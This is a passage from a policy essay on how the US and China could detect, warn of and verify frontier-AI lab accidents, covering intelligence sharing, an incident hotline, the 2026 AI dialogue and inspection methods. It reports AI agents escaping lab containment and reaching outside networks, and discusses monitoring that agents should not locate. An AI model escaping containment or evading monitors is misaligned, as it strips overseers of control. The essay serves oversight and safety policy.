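Arnold's objection is even stronger for accidents. Outsiders can estimate a lab's computing power but know very little about its containment, so a government that attacked a lab for carelessness would be relying on its weakest evidence. The attack might also cause the accident it was meant to prevent. Cutting the power would stop any agents running at the site, but hackers who corrupted a training run or disabled its monitoring could leave the lab with a less safe model or no warning of a problem. A lab that expects sabotage also has good reason to hide its sites and spread them out, which would make it harder to assess.

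### One organisation for every Chinese technology question

In its August 2026 report, IFP recommended a joint organisation for Chinese technology targets, staffed by the CIA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the FBI. The staff would share a building, leadership and computer systems. Analysts there and at the satellite-imagery and defence intelligence agencies would have access to all the raw intercepts and informants' reports on these targets. The analysts would warn of imminent risks and broken safety commitments, and would also tell senior leaders where companies were getting round chip controls. A classified presidential memorandum would set the priorities.

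There are good reasons to collect this information together. A report of smuggled chips changes the estimate of how much computing a lab can do, which matters for assessing the hazard. A broken promise to test models is evidence about safety practice, and one informant might know about both. Few analysts understand frontier AI, so IFP also proposes hiring private specialists to help.

It is less clear that one team should write all the conclusions. The proposed organisation would also study what IFP calls "strategic exploitation targets", so Beijing would be getting warnings about a poorly secured sandbox from the people most interested in breaking in. Officers who catch smugglers are also looking for wrongdoing, and may come to treat a lab's silence as a sign of guilt, as American analysts did with Iraq. More of the findings would also be secret, because a finding based partly on an intercept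 is usually as secret as the intercept.

Washington could keep the joint collection but give accident assessments to a small, separate team, which would publish what it could. Congress did something similar for Russian nuclear safety by requiring a yearly unclassified report with an optional secret annex. A public assessment lets the lab correct mistakes, and Chinese safety researchers can cite it to their own managers. It also shows the lab which indicators foreigners watch, and the lab might then fake them. The team should therefore be more willing to publish conclusions based on evidence that is hard to fake, such as tests of open-weight models, than conclusions based on job adverts.

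CAISI is the obvious body to handle the public part, though its freedom to publish is uncertain. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that administration officials told CAISI in June 2026 to pause its evaluation reports while agencies carried out a new executive order. CAISI's findings on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 still came out in July.

### When analysts find a danger

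Suppose, with invented numbers, that an informant tells Washington that a Chinese lab's test environment can reach the internet. Analysts put the chance of a serious accident in the next year at 20 percent. They think a warning would cut it to 5 percent but has a 30 percent chance of exposing the informant. A warning is worth giving if

0.15 × harm from the accident > 0.30 × harm from exposing the informant

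or, in other words, if the accident would be more than twice as bad. The harm on the right includes what happens to the informant, who could face prison or worse, as well as every later warning that the government would lose.

Staying silent is often the easiest choice for an intelligence service, because any harm falls on other people and may never happen. The CIA kept its reports about Mayak secret for nearly two decades. Silence is harder to justify when the evidence needs no protection. If testers find a dangerous flaw in a model anyone can download, they can tell the developer without risking a source. They can then give the developer time to respond before publishing the flaw to warn users, as security researchers do with ordinary software.

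A private warning has to reach someone who can act on it. The engineers who run a lab's sandbox could fix a flaw in it in an afternoon, but a message from a foreign government might get them suspected of spying. Warning a ministry is safer, but officials may pass the message on slowly or not believe it. In March 2024 the United States privately told Russia that extremists were planning an attack, and its Moscow embassy issued a public alert about concerts. President Putin dismissed such warnings as blackmail. Three days later, gunmen killed more than 140 people at a concert hall near Moscow. A warning about a lab accident would meet the same distrust.

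Going public can force a reluctant government to respond, but it also makes an admission look like a defeat. After the White House leaked its suspicions about Sverdlovsk in 1980, Moscow had even less reason to tell the truth. When the embassy cable about Wuhan leaked, its request for more training became evidence for an accusation. Details of a flaw could also help attackers, so a government that publishes should normally describe the danger without explaining how to exploit the flaw.

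Offers of help worked reasonably well for Soviet-designed reactors, and the aid also brought foreign engineers inside the plants. But the owners could use the improvements as a reason to keep bad reactors running. Pressing for access is more confrontational. Washington could offer to sell more advanced chips in return for inspections, but that offer may be worth less than it was. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China had placed few orders for the H200, the best Nvidia chip it can buy under licence, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

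### The 1986 treaty on early notification

On 26 September 1986, five months after Chernobyl, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. It came into force a month later, and the Soviet Union, the United States and China all signed it. The convention requires a government to notify the countries at risk immediately, either directly or through the IAEA, if radioactive material escapes or is likely to, and could cross a border in amounts that matter for another country's safety. The government must give the time, place and nature of the accident, and then supply what it knows about the cause, the release and the weather. A companion treaty covers requests for help.

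The governments could move quickly because they had agreed on a narrow duty. They did not have to open their plants, accept blame or pay compensation. The duty does not cover accidents with nuclear weapons, though governments can report them voluntarily.

The treaty has worked best when the accident was impossible to hide. Japan was in contact with the IAEA on the day the Fukushima accident began in 2011, though other governments later complained that the information was slow and incomplete. But Russia never declared an accident behind the ruthenium cloud of 2017. The radiation levels abroad were harmless, so Russia could have argued that the treaty required no notice even if Mayak was the source. The government of the country where an accident happens decides whether it is serious enough to report, and the treaty has no penalty for getting this wrong.

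Governments could copy the narrow duty for AI more easily than the threshold. Neighbouring countries can measure radioactivity crossing a border with their own instruments. An escaped agent may cross ten borders within a minute while only reading public web pages. Requiring notice of every crossing would produce too many trivial warnings, but waiting for serious damage would bring the notice too late. It might be better to require notice when a lab can no longer stop an agent that can reach computers outside the lab, whatever the agent has done so far. This rule would also cover a lab that doesn't yet know where its agent has gone.

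### Sharing the idea of a nuclear lock

A permissive action link is a coded lock that stops anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The United States began fitting such locks to its weapons in Europe in the early 1960s. A rogue Soviet officer could have killed Americans by firing a weapon without orders, so Washington wanted Moscow to have locks too. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described the idea in a public speech, partly so that Soviet officials would hear it. The Soviet Union later developed strong controls of its own. Nobody outside Russia knows how much the American hints contributed, since Soviet leaders already had good reasons to control their weapons tightly.

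The idea was easy to share because the speech included no details on how to build or defeat a lock. Sharing equipment was harder. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States secretly spent almost $100 million helping Pakistan guard its nuclear weapons, as *The New York Times* reported in 2007. It provided helicopters, night-vision goggles and detection equipment, but not the locks. American officials worried about the law and about revealing their own designs, and Pakistani officials feared that foreign hardware might contain a hidden switch for disabling their weapons.

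An AI lab could likewise explain how it isolates a test environment, or how it makes sure someone on duty can stop a run, without handing over its model or software. Other labs could then build their own versions without having to trust a rival's code. Methods that still work when an attacker knows about them would be the safest to share. If a lab relies on its agents not knowing where the monitoring is, it would have to leave the location out of its explanation.

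### From Beijing to Shenzhen

The two governments first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. Camp and Bachman (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, considered this the most significant result of the talks. The Geneva channel ended with the change of president in Washington. Asia Society blames this mainly on how the channel was staffed, since diplomats and White House officials ran it without an institution that had both technical knowledge and authority over frontier models.

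At the Beijing summit in May 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi revived the idea. China's Foreign Ministry announced an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, but two months later the US government still hadn't issued a matching statement. Soon after the summit, Bessent said talks on keeping powerful models away from criminals and terrorists would probably begin within four to eight weeks, according to Karson and Koh.

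About four months later, on Sunday 20 September, economic officials from both countries discussed a channel for AI concerns (eNCA, *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China as officials set stage*, 2026). The Chinese Commerce Ministry later said the countries' first AI dialogue took place during this round of trade talks (*Global Times*, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Bessent described plans for an emergency hotline and named runaway agents among the main risks, according to Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話* (2026). OpenAI's second escape also happened on 20 September, and the company disclosed it on 25 September, the last day of Xi's state visit to Washington.

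The visit produced an agreement in principle. The seventh of eight points in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) establishes an AI dialogue, with the next exchange in November, and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The two militaries also promised to conclude a separate memorandum on crisis communication. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said both sides had agreed to use that term for AI, though the Chinese list calls it AI. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would tell the other.

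In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that he expected the two sides to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release. He also warned against illusions about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The planned exchange on testing is important for accident risk because an incident channel is useful only after something has gone wrong.

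Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not launch major military operations by itself. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that Xi called more generally for coordination against AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. Nine days after the meeting, neither side had explained how the military understanding would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

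That understanding does little about accidents at commercial labs, since an agent that escapes from a coding test isn't making a military decision. Neither Xinhua's account nor Bessent's reported remarks about the meeting mention the incident channel, so there was still no public agreement on its threshold, hosts or response times. On 24 November the legal scholar Gilad Abiri still described the next round of the dialogue as due that month. In a commentary for Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), he argued that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system.

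Disputes over chips also continued, and in the week of the summit the Commerce Department tightened its limits on Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in data centres abroad. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reported that the trade board had held its first meeting by video on 13 November, so at least one of the year's new mechanisms was running. The presidents are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

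### A hotline that somebody answers

Soon after the May summit, Karson and Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, drafted a provisional design for an incident channel. It would be voluntary, bilateral and run by civilian agencies. Governments would use it for malfunctions, loss of control, theft by outsiders and other shared dangers, but not for their attacks on each other. A three-tier framework would set out when to use the channel and how it works in each case. The framework borrows a distinction made by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, between sharing information, reporting an incident and responding to one.

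Existing hotlines have a poor record. China did not answer calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline after American aircraft bombed its Belgrade embassy in 1999, or after an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in 2001. A call on the defence line requires 48 hours' notice. The break-in at Hugging Face lasted about four days, so a call requested at the start would have taken place about halfway through.

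The Belgrade case is particularly discouraging because the United States was at fault and wanted to explain. A government that wants to admit an AI accident may find that its calls go unanswered, especially if the other side's leaders haven't decided how to respond. Written messages would help, because technical staff could act on them before any leader was ready to talk. Washington and Moscow have exchanged written notices through their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers since the late 1980s. The State Department hosts the American centre, which is one reason Karson and Koh suggest that the department also host the AI channel, with CAISI providing the expertise. They suggest the Foreign Ministry and the Cyberspace Administration, China's main AI regulator, for the Chinese side. They also want staff to exchange routine messages between emergencies, so that the channel is already in use when a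 real warning has to be sent.

Treasury and trade officials have led the talks. This gives the dialogue access to both presidents, but Asia Society notes that Bessent's small staff has little experience in AI policy. The arrangement also ties the dialogue to tariffs. If the trade truce collapses, a government might suspend all the talks, including the channel it would need in an emergency.

Karson and Koh's proposed definition of an incident may be too narrow, because it covers only events that endanger life or property and need an urgent, large-scale response. The Hugging Face break-in probably wouldn't have qualified, although an early message about it could have prevented a misunderstanding if the victim had been Chinese. The three tiers might solve this if the lowest one covered minor escapes.

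The channel would be easier to agree on if it excluded disputes over attribution, but a government that finds strange agents in its power company's network mainly wants to know whether someone sent them deliberately. The other side would need to say that the agents are its own and got there by accident, but an attacker could say the same. The message would be more convincing if it came early and included facts that helped the victim, such as which servers the agents were using, which passwords they had stolen, and how to shut them out. A government covering for a deliberate attack would be reluctant to provide those details.

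Even an honest government can only report what it knows, and Hugging Face noticed the July break-in before OpenAI did. If the agents had reached a Chinese company, the first useful warning might have come from the victim, so the channel should carry questions as well as warnings. Beijing could ask whether an American lab recognised the traffic, and CAISI could check with the labs.

### What the talks reveal

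Safety talks also produce intelligence. Jeannette Chu, an export control officer at the American embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, said in July that dialogue shows Washington where Chinese AI is going and what has succeeded or failed. She added that without it, the United States would be less able to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, attributed this view to former senior officials more broadly.

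This is a good argument for persuading sceptics in Washington, but officials in Beijing can read it too. If they expect the Americans to look for weaknesses, they will send diplomats with prepared answers and keep the engineers at home. The talks would lose most of their value for judging safety practice, since few diplomats know who can stop a training run. Each side will learn something about the other whatever they promise, so it would be more realistic to agree on subjects where a frank answer would be of little use to an attacker. For example, they could discuss how a lab trains its night staff rather than which alerts those staff tend to miss.

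Camp and Bachman propose bringing more scientists into unofficial talks and giving American national laboratories a leading role. They work at one of these laboratories, Sandia, which has a centre for cooperative monitoring and useful experience of checking agreements between countries that distrust each other. Sandia is also a nuclear weapons laboratory, so Chinese companies might prefer to meet its staff in a third country.

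### Looking inside with the host's consent

Cooperation could provide the evidence that is missing from a distance. The measures below are at very different stages.

| Measure | What it could show | Maturity | What a host would fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange of testing methods | Whether the other side looks for the same dangers | Ready to start; institutes already test foreign models | Revealing hacking techniques or gaps in its own tests |
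| Visits and drills | Whether staff notice a failure and can stop it | Familiar from nuclear plants; untried between rival AI powers | Theft, recruitment of staff, scouting for sabotage |
| Power meters inside data centres | When the chips are busy; whether a pause really happened | Ordinary meters exist; ones that both sides trust need work | Hidden transmitters; clues to training methods |
| Spot checks on computation | Whether the lab trained or tested what it declared | Research and early prototypes | Exposure of the model's weights and data |

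IFP believes that a reliable international agreement today would probably need large-scale inspections or the closure of data centres. To create less drastic options, it wants CAISI and industry to form a consortium that would develop verification technology, provide hardware for testing it, and build one fully verifiable data centre. It also recommends prize competitions and government research programmes. Some of the technology has yet to be invented. IFP would use the dialogue with China to prepare verification measures and draft joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI abilities.

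A meter on each hall's power supply would record the load minute by minute. Chips in a large training run work in step, so their power use tends to rise and fall together, while demand from customers follows the time of day. After an accident, a lab could use the record to show that it had paused training, which would be hard to confirm by satellite. But the meter can't identify the model or show whether anyone is supervising it. The host might also tamper with the meter or run pointless calculations to hide a change. Engineers from both countries could build the meter together and inspect every part, then send only hourly totals abroad.

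Spot checks would be more informative. In a 2023 proposal by the researcher Yonadav Shavit, chips would save occasional snapshots of the model's weights during training. The lab would declare its data and code, and an inspector would rerun short segments to see whether they led from one snapshot to the next. If 5 percent of the segments were false, an inspector who checked 20 at random would have a 64 percent chance of finding at least one. Checking 60 would raise the chance to 95 percent and, in a run of 10,000 segments, would mean repeating only 0.6 percent of the computation.

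Chips round numbers in slightly different ways, so an honest rerun may not match exactly. The inspector also needs a computer that can't leak the weights, and must know that the snapshots cover all the lab's chips. For accident risk, applying the same idea to safety tests may be more useful. An inspector could rerun a random sample of the tests a lab says it did and compare the scores. This would catch invented results, but not a lab that had chosen easy tests.

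Exchanging methods could start soonest. Asia Society expects agreements to grow in layers over at least one to two years, with technical channels between experts and limited measures on dangers that both governments already recognise. It suggests that the easiest early subject may be AI that helps people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, since neither government wants that ability to spread. The US Department of Energy has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top-secret setting since April 2024, and developers are sharing the method behind a resulting safeguard through the Frontier Model Forum. Hacking is harder to discuss, because a good test of hacking ability can also show how to hack, and the new American benchmark is classified.

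Visits would reveal the most about containment. A visitor could ask the night shift to halt a harmless practice run, time the response, and see whether the person on duty has to wake a manager first. The host could rehearse the drill, so the visitor should choose the hour. Labs could hold the first drills in a rented hall with an old model, where there is little to steal. That would show whether the staff have a workable procedure, although they might be more hesitant to stop a run that had already cost the company hundreds of millions of dollars.
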